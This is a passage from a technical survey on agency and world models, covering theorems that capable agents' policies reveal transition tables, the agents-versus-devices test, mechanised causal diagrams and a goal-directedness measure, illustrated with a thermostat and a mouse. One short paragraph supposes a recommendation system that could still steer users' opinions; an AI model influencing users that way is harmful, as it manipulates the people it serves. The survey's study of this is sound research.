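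Their agents also need what they call a grain of uncertainty, meaning that every history must have a probability above zero. Otherwise, asking about an action the agent is certain not to take leads to the undefined fraction that produced the failure symbol. Including one universe where everything happens at random meets this condition, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. Suppose a predictor has only two hypotheses, the thermostat in its room and a universe where heater settings and temperatures are random. After a long record of the usual cycle, it is almost certain of the first. If someone then asks what follows when the heater is off at 2 degrees, the first hypothesis is ruled out, because the thermostat never does that. Only the random universe is left, so the predictor gives each of the five temperatures a probability of 1/5.

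The convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers only histories that the true universe can produce. A predictor with a separate hypothesis about the room would keep that hypothesis when someone asked about a different heater setting, and would predict 1 degree. It too would have no observations of the heater being off at 2, so its prediction would depend on its assumption that the room loses a degree at 2, as it does at 3.

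## What a policy reveals about the world

A record of the thermostat's undisturbed cycle doesn't show what happens when the heater is off at 2 degrees. Someone can learn much more about an agent's environment by giving the agent new goals and watching which action it chooses. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices are enough to work out approximately how its environment responds to every action in every state.

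The environment is a controlled Markov process. It has a finite set of states, at least two actions, and a table P(s' | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. The table never changes, the agent can see the state, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. In this setting, a world model is an approximate copy of the table. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy without randomness.

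The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a given action in a given state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in order, and the number of parts is the goal's depth. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, and one with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal one.

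### A choice between two bets

Suppose the heater in the room is unreliable. When it is on, the room warms by a degree with probability 0.7 and otherwise cools by a degree. Someone who doesn't know the figure of 0.7 can get it from an agent that is good at reaching goals in this room, by setting a goal that the agent can achieve in either of two ways:

- turn the heater on at the first step, and then have the room warm at most k of the next ten times that the heater is on at 2 degrees;
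- leave the heater off at the first step, and then have the room warm more than k of those ten times.

After the first step, the agent can only keep returning to 2 degrees and turning the heater on, and the rest depends on chance. Its first action therefore commits it to one of two bets, and it should choose the one it is more likely to win.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
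|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | off |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | off |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | on |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | on |

An optimal agent changes its first action when k reaches 7, the median number of successes. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. Nobody has to run the heater, because the estimate depends only on the agent's first action. Repeating the procedure for each state, action and next state fills in the whole table, including the combinations that the thermostat's cycle never visits.

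A less capable agent gives a rougher answer. With δ = 0.4, an agent may choose the worse bet if its chance is at least 60% of the better one's. This is just true at k = 7, so the agent might not switch until k = 8, which would give an estimate of 0.8. In general, if P is the true probability, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n is the depth of the goals. Ten attempts need a depth of 21, because each attempt adds two parts to the goal and the first action adds one more. For the unreliable heater and δ = 0.4, the error is therefore at most 0.19.

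For any δ below 1, the error bound goes to zero as the goals get longer. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal one on goals with 10,000 attempts reveals a probability of one half to within 0.016. But if a transition happens once in a thousand tries and the goals involve only a hundred attempts, the median number of successes is zero, and so is the estimate. The agent can then be optimal at these goals without knowing that the transition is possible.

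### Twenty states and five actions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, each of which could lead to at most 5 states. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell as training increased and as the goals became longer:

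| Training steps | Maximum goal depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer goals barely helped the procedure recover knowledge from the least trained agents, which had little to recover. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of the agents, but the procedure still worked because they did well on average.

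An important limitation of the experiment is that the agents were model-based, meaning that each learned an explicit table of transitions and used it to plan. The results show that the procedure can use an agent's choices alone to recover a model that is known to be there, but not what it would recover from an agent built without one.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The result requires longer goals. Suppose an agent cares only about the next state, and someone asks it to get from 2 degrees to 3 in one step. If it turns the heater on, this shows that heating is at least as likely to work as not heating. It doesn't reveal the two probabilities, because the agent would make the same choice whether they were 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.2 and 0.1.

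Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover anything about the size of these probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at such goals. Their proof considers environments in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any value of a given probability, from 0 to 1. Goals with many attempts avoid this problem because they turn a probability into a count that the agent must compare with a threshold.

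### Random choices and hidden states

If an agent tosses a coin to choose between the two bets and then carries out its choice well, it succeeds at least half as often as an optimal agent, but its choices reveal nothing about what it knows. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) therefore requires δ to be below 1/2 when policies can be random. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound is looser. With 400 attempts, δ = 0.4 and a true probability of 0.7, the bound rises from 0.030 to 0.049.

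Cifuentes also finds simpler goals that work for deterministic agents. Instead of considering "at most 7 of 10", which covers 968 sequences of warming and cooling, the agent chooses between a run of warmings and a run of coolings. An optimal agent would rather bet on three warmings in a row (probability 0.343) than on one cooling (0.3), and would rather bet on one cooling than on four warmings in a row (0.240). These two choices put the heater's success rate between 0.68 and 0.72. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than before.

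The result holds even if the agent can't see the state. The goals concern the room's real temperature, so a blind agent can flip the switch at random until the heater has been on at 2 degrees ten times. Only its first action requires knowledge, and it may achieve the goal without finding out. This works because the goals have no deadline, and Cifuentes notes that penalising slowness might make the result false. The result fails if the goals concern observations instead of real states. If every temperature produces the same reading, the best policy doesn't depend on the table, so nothing about the table can be recovered from it.

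In Nayebi's observation-based goals, the agent bets on whether its future readings will fall in a certain set if it takes a given sequence of actions. Even optimal bets show only whether the probability is above or below one half, so an agent would bet the same way on an event with a probability of 0.6 as on one with 0.9. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. With ten lotteries at evenly spaced odds, an optimal agent's choices give the probability with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05.

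### Competence on average

Nayebi also requires an agent to do well only on average over all transitions and all values of the threshold k, rather than at every goal. The agent's average shortfall, as a fraction of the best possible success rate, is called the regret and is again written δ.

The cost of choosing the worse bet depends on how unequal the two chances are. Let the margin be the amount by which the better bet's chance exceeds one half. If the chances are 0.75 and 0.25, the margin is 0.25, and an agent that chooses the worse bet loses two thirds of its possible success. For a margin γ, the lost fraction is c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). An agent with low average regret can therefore rarely be wrong about bets with a large margin. Regret says little about the close bets, but there are few of them, because they occur only when k is near the median. This gives

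average error ≤ t/√n + δ/c + O(1/n), with t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).

Here n is the number of attempts, not the depth of the goal, and γ can be any margin between 0 and 1/2. O(1/n) is a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

If γ = 0.25, then t ≈ 1.73 and c ≈ 0.67. With 400 attempts and an average regret of 0.02, the close bets contribute 1.73/20 ≈ 0.087 and the mistakes on the other bets contribute 0.02/0.67 ≈ 0.03. The average error is at most about 0.12, apart from the small remainder. More attempts reduce the first term but not the second, so at this margin the bound never falls below 0.03. Richens and colleagues' bound does go to zero, but it assumes the agent never does badly at any of the relevant goals.

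### Does the switch have to work?

Nayebi requires two actions and also assumes that actions can change what happens next. Richens and colleagues don't make the second assumption, and neither proof of recovery uses it.

Suppose someone cuts the wire to the heater, and the room now warms with probability 0.7 and cools with probability 0.3 regardless of the switch's position. An optimal agent would still choose its first action as in the table of bets, because the goal refers to the position of the switch as well as the temperature. The procedure would therefore recover the probability of 0.7 from an agent that has no effect on the room. The first flick of the switch only records which bet the agent has chosen. In Nayebi's version with hidden states, the agent has a separate "report bit" for its bets that has no effect on the environment.

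These theorems therefore apply to a forecaster as well as to a controller. If the switch works, and heating and not heating have different effects, the recovered table shows what the agent could bring about by choosing one or the other. If the wire is cut and the goals refer only to temperatures, every policy does equally well at every goal, so the agent's choices reveal nothing about the room.

#### Choosing and intervening

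The recovered table describes the effects of actions only if choosing an action is equivalent to intervening on it, so that P(s' | s, a) equals P(s' | s, do(a)). This holds if the agent's choice depends only on the goal, the history and its own randomness. It can fail if the choice and the outcome share a cause that the model leaves out, as with the expert who knew which box held the prize.

Suppose that wind stops the heater from warming the room half the time, and that a device that uses weather forecasts turns the heater on only when the air is calm. The conditional probability that the room warms, given that the heater is on, is then 1, but the probability that it warms under an intervention that turns the heater on is 1/2.

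Nayebi allows for a difference of up to ε between the two probabilities and adds ε to the error bound. In the example, ε is 0.5, which makes the bound almost useless. The agent's answers can't show how large ε is, so anyone who uses the result needs separate evidence about what influences the agent's choices.

### What would have happened otherwise

If choosing amounts to intervening, the table can be used to answer questions about what will happen if the agent turns the heater on. It cannot generally be used to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether the room would have warmed just now if the heater had been on instead of off. Nayebi proves this with two models, which can be restated in terms of rooms. In both, a hidden fair coin decides at each step whether the room warms or cools.

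| | Switch off | Switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Room A warms on | heads | heads |
| Room B warms on | heads | tails |

In both rooms, the probability of warming is 1/2 in either switch position, so the rooms have the same table and the same optimal policies. Suppose the switch was off and the room warmed, which means the coin landed heads. If the switch had been on, Room A would still have warmed, but Room B would have cooled.

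The switch makes no difference in Room A and reverses every outcome in Room B. Only Room B has an action channel, but even an experimenter who set the switch from outside couldn't tell the rooms apart without seeing the coin. They would need to know what the same coin toss would have produced with the other action. This problem does not arise in a deterministic environment such as the original room, where the table gives the exact result of each action.

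An earlier result, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns changes in the environment instead of changes in the goal. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model. They argue that this takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose temperature and humidity change together within each step because one affects the other. A table of transitions for the pair is enough to plan for any goal, but it usually doesn't show which affects the other. An agent would need to know this if someone installed a machine that held the humidity constant.

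### How many bits one policy carries

The procedures so far require asking one agent many questions, but Harwood and colleagues need only one policy that is optimal for one reward. Their figure of exactly n log m bits, for n states and m actions, assumes an observer who considers all possible transition tables equally likely (a uniform prior). The proof compares all mⁿ deterministic policies and has two main steps.

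The first step uses symmetry to show that each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. For example, two policies might differ only at 2 degrees, where one heats and the other does not. Every environment has a twin in which the effects of "on" and "off" at 2 degrees are swapped. The heating policy performs as well in any environment as the other policy does in its twin, so if one is optimal in the original, the other is optimal in the twin. Swapping entries in the tables doesn't change the volume of a set of environments, so the two policies are optimal in sets of equal volume. The same argument works for any two policies, with a swap in every state where they differ.

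The second step is to show that policies almost never tie. The difference in reward between two policies is an analytic function of the probabilities in the table, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It can't be zero everywhere, because we can construct an environment where one policy does better. Almost every environment therefore has exactly one optimal policy. Learning which policy is optimal leaves only 1/mⁿ of the possible environments, so it provides log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits of information.

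The optimal policy for the room is one of 32, so it carries 5 bits of information. An environment with one action has only one policy, which carries none. Five bits is very little compared with the table, which has 40 independent probabilities, and many environments that respond quite differently to the heater share the same optimal policy.

The result covers any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same in every state, whether the agent maximises a discounted sum, a long-run average or, with a minor condition, a total over a fixed number of steps. It also holds for any prior that stays the same when someone relabels the actions. An observer who already knows that "on" means heating does not have such a prior and may learn less. Whatever the prior, the observer can learn at most n log m bits.

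If the switch's wire were cut, all policies would be equally good, since the reward depends only on states. Such environments have probability zero under the uniform prior, so using this prior assumes that actions change transitions. The original room is also an exception if it starts at 2 degrees and the reward is for being at 2 or 3. An agent that heats at 2 and not at 3 never reaches 0, 1 or 4, so its actions in those states don't matter and eight policies tie for best.

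### A model in the policy or a model in the agent

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, because any sufficiently capable agent must have learned a model. The theorem establishes that the policy, treated as a function from goals and histories to actions, determines the table of transitions. This result concerns the information in a policy, whereas the agent structure problem concerns a system's parts, which can differ between systems with the same policy.

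In the bets about the heater, for example, the best first action is "off" for k from 0 to 6 and "on" for k from 7 to 10. One device could store these eleven answers as a list. Another could store the number 0.7 and calculate the chances each time. Their answers are the same, so the procedure recovers 0.7 from both. But the second device is much easier to correct if the heater changes. The planner and the five-row table that shared the thermostat's policy differed in the same way.

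Altair's cap on description length would exclude a table with an entry for every goal, because the number of goals, as Cifuentes notes, grows doubly exponentially with depth. But the proof needs only the either-or goals. For ten attempts in the room, there are 50 combinations of state, action and next state with 11 thresholds each, so a list of 550 first actions and a simple rule for carrying out the bets would be enough. Needing so few goals makes the theorem a stronger result about information but a weaker one about structure.

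The extraction is still much more meaningful than finding a model of the waves in Thobani's radioactive rock. Finding that model generally requires looking at the sea, whereas the procedure of Richens and colleagues uses only the agent's choices and is the same for every agent and environment that meets their assumptions. The information it recovers also helps explain the agent's success, because an agent that switched bets at the wrong threshold would fail more often. Richens and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses a model for planning, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. They also point out that if an agent is competent only by the standards of its own mistaken model, the procedure returns that mistaken model.

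#### Models from agents that do not predict

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, extract a model of the environment from agents built without one. These agents store Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking each action in each state, with later rewards counting for less. They do not predict the next state. But if the Q-values are right, an action's value equals the expected reward at the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Letcher and colleagues search for the transitions that make an agent's stored values satisfy this equation as closely as possible, given its policy and the reward for each goal.

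Values for a single goal may not be enough to determine where each action leads. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, the best value of a state depends only on its distance from the exit, so the values don't show which of two equally distant states an action leads to. Values for several goals can resolve the ambiguity. In a finite environment with random transitions, exact values for as many goals as there are states determine the whole table of transition probabilities for almost any choice of rewards.

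In one experiment, agents learned to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The extracted model predicted the arm's movements very accurately, with a normalised squared error of about 0.0001, although the Q-values were rough. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the model. These policies were nearly optimal at reaching a target joint velocity, even though the original agents had trained only on positions.

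The original agents' values therefore contained enough information for the new task, but using it took an extraction algorithm and a separate planning process. Those values covered only the four positions. An agent with a world model and a search process to query it could have planned for the target velocity itself. So the arm is a good example of a system that has the information in a model but lacks the structure that the agent structure problem is about.

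It can also be hard to tell how much of an extracted model comes from the agent. In a simulation of a car on a hill, one agent was trained to reach target positions and another to reach target velocities. The models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as evidence that agents with different objectives can encode similar models. But the two models also share most of their errors, some of which may come from using the same training or extraction method.

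#### What memory has to distinguish

Nayebi's theorem about memory comes closer to a conclusion about what is inside an agent. Suppose again that half of all rooms have the switch wired backwards. Two devices have each tried the switch, one in an ordinary room and one in a reversed room, and both now read 2 degrees. Each has to bet on whether an output of 1 will bring its room to 3 degrees, which it will in the ordinary room but not in the reversed one.

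If a design's memory is in the same state after both histories, it must bet with the same probabilities in both rooms, so its average regret over the two rooms is exactly 1/2. Any design with lower average regret must therefore have different memory states after the two histories. This conclusion about internal states follows from behaviour alone, but it requires very little of them. A single stored bit recording whether the switch is reversed would be enough, with a two-row table to turn it into a bet.

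## Telling an agent from a device that maps inputs to outputs

A thermostat can act on its environment, but a five-row table describes everything it does. Calling it a device in the strict sense means claiming that describing it as having a goal adds nothing to the table. Researchers have proposed two formal tests of that claim. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares how well rules and goals explain a record of behaviour. Kenton and colleagues change the effects of a system's actions and check whether the system adapts its behaviour.

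### Two explanations of one record

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it would do, given some beliefs and desires. Orseau and colleagues use a calculation to choose between these stances.

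An observer has a record of a system's inputs and outputs and a list of possible devices, each of which is a rule that gives probabilities for the next output. The observer also has a list of possible goals. For each goal, the observer works out the best actions in the system's environment and assumes that the system takes one of them, apart from an unknown rate of mistakes. With a weight w for every item on the lists, the two mixtures are

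M_d = Σ w_d P(outputs | inputs, device d)

M_g = Σ w_u P(outputs | inputs, goal u).

If the observer initially thinks that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The goal mixture needs an action channel, meaning a way for the system's outputs to affect its environment. To find the best action, the observer has to know where the other actions would have led. If no output makes a difference to any goal, as when the thermometer's readings don't change the room, all outputs are equally good and the goals predict them no better than chance.

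Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices react only to the last move and to what is in the next cell in that direction, which gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion deterministic rules. They list four possible goals, one for each balloon. In the table, each score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gives to the triangle's moves, so a lower score means a better explanation.

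| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | about 4 in a billion |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | below 1 in 10 million |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a detour | 83.5 | 72.0 | 0.99999 |
| Heads for magenta, then for green | 64.5 | 30.3 | almost 1 |
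| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. The triangle still counts as an agent because the blue balloon is hard to reach, and a rule that reacts only to the next cell would rarely get there. Accounting for the change of target required a version of the goal mixture that lets a goal change with a probability that falls over time. Without it, the agent score would have been 92.1 and the triangle would have counted as a device.

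The random moves favour a device, but neither explanation fits them well. Giving each direction a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than both. The formula compares only these two explanations, so a probability of 0.92 for "device" can mean only that the goals explained the moves slightly worse.

The wall-follower shows that the classification depends heavily on what the lists include. One could describe it as wanting to avoid walls, but that goal is not one of the four. Orseau and colleagues argue that the description loses its appeal once someone notices the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right".

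### A stone, a thermostat and a Go program

One of Dennett's examples, a falling stone, shows what result the comparison should give outside the grid. The stone could be described as wanting to reach the ground, but this wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola when thrown. Newton's laws predict the path directly, so the stone is a device.

The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is the opposite case. It plays well even without searching ahead. The network is purely reactive in the sense that it turns a board position into a move, but describing that rule takes a huge list of numbers, and "It wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description. By this test the network is an agent, even though it has none of the search that Altair's account of agent structure requires.

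The thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Suppose the goals in the room are to stay at 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 or 3–4 degrees, with equal weights, and the device mixture has to learn a separate probability of heating for each temperature, as Orseau and colleagues' devices do for each situation. The thermostat's usual cycle then gives a probability of agency of 0.40 after 4 steps, 0.59 after 20 and 0.87 after 100. The figure rises because the devices have to learn two probabilities, one for 2 degrees and one for 3, while each goal has only one error rate.

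That result depends more on the lists than on the thermostat. If the devices are instead six possible heating thresholds with a single error rate, the probability levels off at 0.6. The timer gets the same figures as the thermostat when the rules and goals are the same, because their undisturbed records are identical.

Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in their subtitle, *A Relative Definition of Agency*. The lists would be less arbitrary if they included every computable rule and gave shorter ones more weight. But one such rule is a general planner with a goal attached, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner to the description. Penalising rules that take long to compute reduces this problem, but it also favours describing things as agents, because the time agents spend planning isn't penalised. Orseau and colleagues suggest lowering the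 weights of the goals to compensate.

### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues object that a record contains only what a system did. On their view, an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would have stayed where it was if the pipe had been wider. But a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

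Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go (X) only with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The expected utility of choosing right is

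pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and that of choosing left is 0.30.

| Probability of not slipping, p | Probability of cheese on the right, q | Value of right | Value of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that knows about these changes should switch sides when either number changes, and switch back when both do. A mouse that always goes right would have the same record in the first row as a mouse that adapts.

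Kenton and colleagues express this difference by pairing each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the number p, that of U is q, and that of D is the mouse's decision rule. An ordinary causal diagram has arrows from D to X and from X to U. The mechanised version adds arrows between mechanisms, and those from p and q to the decision rule run in the opposite direction. These arrows mean that the mouse chooses as it does because of what its choice would lead to.

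Changing a mechanism is a pre-policy intervention in Hammond and colleagues' sense, and changing an ordinary variable after the mouse has settled on a policy is a post-policy one. Suppose someone puts the mouse in the grid repeatedly. Moving the cheese to the left in most trials changes q, and the mouse can learn about the change and adjust. Moving the cheese in a single trial, after the mouse has finished learning, gives it no chance to adjust, so only the longer-lasting change can reveal an agent.

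### How the algorithm finds decisions and goals

The method starts without knowing which variables are decisions. It holds all variables fixed except two, changes one of the two, and draws an arrow if the distribution of the other changes. It repeats this for every pair of variables, including the mechanisms. The researcher then looks for arrows between mechanisms that reveal a goal. Such an arrow, from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, has to pass two checks:

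- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when W no longer affects anything else;
- V's mechanism stops responding when V no longer affects anything.

An arrow that passes both identifies V as a decision and W as a utility.

In the mouse example, the arrow from q to the decision rule passes both checks. It passes the first because nothing lies downstream of the cheese, so there is nothing to disconnect. It passes the second because the mouse would have no reason to respond to q if its choice no longer affected its position. The arrow from p fails the first check, because the mouse would stop responding to the ice if the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up. The algorithm therefore classifies the mouse's position as a means and the cheese as its goal.

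The second check is whether the response depends on the action channel. Suppose rewiring the heater jolts the thermostat and shifts its threshold by a degree. The thermostat's rule then responds to a change in the heater, but it would have shifted in the same way with its output wire cut. The thermostat's setting does not count as a decision, because the response does not depend on what the thermostat's output brings about.

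Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the right diagram if five assumptions hold. One is that agents respond optimally to every intervention on a mechanism. Another rules out cases such as a human and a robot that share one goal, which the algorithm would merge into a single agent. The result also depends on the modeller's choice of variables, which is the frame-dependence that Abel and colleagues describe. For example, a common type of learning program has a "critic" that estimates how good each action is and an "actor" that follows the critic's estimates. The algorithm finds two agents if the model has a variable for each, but only one if the model leaves out the critic.

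A mechanised diagram can show influence that an ordinary one leaves out. To stop a recommendation system from pushing people towards extreme views, Everitt, Carey and others suggested rewarding it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. Their diagram contained no path by which the system would gain from changing the user's opinions. But if engineers built the user model from past clicks, the model would depend on how content shifts people's opinions, and so would what the system learns to recommend. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system could still be steering its users.

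### Reversing the heater

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat whose heater someone has altered so that it cools. A setting of 1 now cools the room by a degree and a setting of 0 warms it by a degree, so T' = T + 1 − 2a within the usual limits. The thermostat reads 2 and outputs 1, so the room cools to 1. It outputs 1 again, and the room cools to 0. The room stays there because the thermostat keeps outputting 1, the setting that used to heat it.

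The table also includes the timer and the earlier device that tests the switch before choosing how to use it. Here, that device tests the switch by setting it to 1.

| Device | Temperature, ordinary heater | Temperature, reversed heater |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Timer | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 |
| Device that tests the switch | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 2, 3, 2 |

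The timer keeps the room warmer than the thermostat does, but only by luck, since its rule hasn't changed either. Neither device is an agent by this definition. The thermostat responds to the temperature, which distinguished it from the timer when someone opened a window, but it doesn't respond when the effect of its own output changes.

#### The thermostat and its designer

The designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent when it is taken together with the process that created it. This is awkward because the designers would be agents even without the thermostat, so we seem to learn little about the device itself by including them. When Kenton and colleagues presented the paper on a forum, a reader complained that this use of "agent" is easy to misunderstand.

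The reply is that simple systems often get their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Considering how a system was made separates some cases. The way the heater works helps to explain why the thermostat has its rule, whereas nothing about the pipe explains the rock's size, unless a plumber chose the rock. Russell and Norvig's clock that adjusts itself in Australia is like the thermostat in this respect.

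#### Policies that no longer learn

The same reasoning applies to machine learning. Reinforcement learning would produce a different policy in a different environment, so the training process is an agent. According to Kenton and colleagues, the policy itself generally isn't an agent once training ends and its weights stop changing.

This verdict is less convincing for systems that adapt without changing their weights. The device that tests the switch still works when the heater is reversed, though its program never changes. Whether it passes depends on how a policy is defined. Reversing the heater changes the device's map from temperatures to settings but not its full map from histories to settings. If the policy is the full map, the algorithm would hold everything else fixed, including the result of the first step, and find no response to the heater.

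Language models raise this problem on a larger scale, since they can change their approach during a conversation while their weights stay the same. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) bases a graded notion of "functional agency" on the definition of Kenton and colleagues. Under this notion, a system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. The paper excludes the thermostat, which it classes as having no outcome model and no adaptation. It credits language models with adapting to context, robotic grippers with updating their policy parameters, and humans with revising how they learn. This grading avoids calling a model with fixed weights a mere device, but it gives up the experimental procedure that made the original definition precise.

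The device that tests the switch adapts to a change without a search process, so passing the adaptation test doesn't settle the agent structure problem. But a system would need much more knowledge to adapt to a large range of changes, as Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models shows.

### The rock and the record

The rock in the pipe is a problem for the comparison of rules and goals, at least in the form Orseau and colleagues used on the grid. Suppose the rock has four possible outputs, staying put or rolling in one of three directions, and an observer sees it stay put for 20 steps. Staying put is the best choice for only one of four equally weighted goals, keeping the pipe blocked. Under these goals, the record has a probability of about 1/84. Under the device mixture, which has to learn from scratch that the rock always does the same thing, the probability is 1/1,771. The comparison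 therefore makes the rock about 21 times more likely to be an agent than a device.

An observer could avoid classifying a rock as an agent by adding "never moves" to the list of devices. If that rule had a tenth of the devices' total weight, the device explanation would be about eight times as likely as the agent explanation. This works for rocks because the rule is simple. A system with a complicated rule that happened to suit its surroundings would still count as an agent, and observing it longer in the same surroundings would only strengthen that conclusion. Kenton and colleagues add that the comparison provides little evidence when a system makes a single choice between two options, because no goal can make the description of that choice much shorter.

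*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes a more general obstacle. It lets the observer choose both the system's goal and the environment the system supposedly believes it is in, and proves that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some such pair. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the policy makes success impossible. For instance, the timer behaves optimally if it is taken to believe that it must alternate between heating and not heating or fail for ever. If every deterministic system is an ideal agent under some interpretation, no test of behaviour can pick out the ideal agents among them.

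McGregor and colleagues aim this result partly at the approach of Orseau and colleagues, but describe it as a challenge to overcome. Orseau and colleagues have a partial answer, because their observer uses the real environment and gives less weight to complicated goals. The goal "alternate or fail for ever" is as long as the rule it is meant to explain, so it gains nothing as an explanation. McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone would find such an interpretation useful, and admit that their theory cannot yet rank interpretations. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) makes a related proposal, which is to check whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with updating beliefs about a hidden state and acting optimally on them. This method also does not compare predictions.

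### Experiments that nobody can run

Testing for adaptation avoids these problems because it doesn't rely on the record, but it can require many experiments. The model of the mouse has three ordinary variables and three mechanisms. Even if each had only two possible values, comparing every pair under every setting of the other four could take 480 comparisons. With ten ordinary variables and ten mechanisms, the number is about 100 million. Kenton and colleagues note that there are faster methods, which require more assumptions about the system. In a forum discussion, Kenton suggested merging variables when there are too many comparisons to make, and expected that this would usually preserve whether the model contains any agents, though perhaps not how many.

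Some of the interventions are impossible, such as changing the laws of physics to see whether a bacterium would swim differently. Others are laborious, since testing a trained policy together with its training process means training it again for each change. The system must also be able to find out about the change. A mouse that hasn't had time to learn that the cheese has moved won't change its behavior, so the algorithm would fail to identify it as an agent. The method is most practical in software, where a researcher can copy the system, alter its surroundings and run it again.

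*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection, that nothing in the theory determines which variables are mechanisms. One can draw the mouse's situation with p and q as mechanisms or as ordinary variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are drawn as mechanisms. Repeated trials give the distinction some content, since a mechanism is then whatever stays the same from one trial to the next, but this doesn't help if the situation occurs only once.

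### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares predictions based on a goal with pure chance. For a goal with utility U, they consider policies that choose option d with probability proportional to exp(β E[U | d]), where E[U | d] is the expected utility of d. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy comes closer to always choosing the best option. For a single decision with n options,

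MEG = max over β of the average of [log P_β(d) − log(1/n)],

where the average runs over the choices the system really makes.

In their version of the mouse example, the mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting value of β also gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The average logarithm is then −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does one that always runs away, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such behaviour a negative sign.

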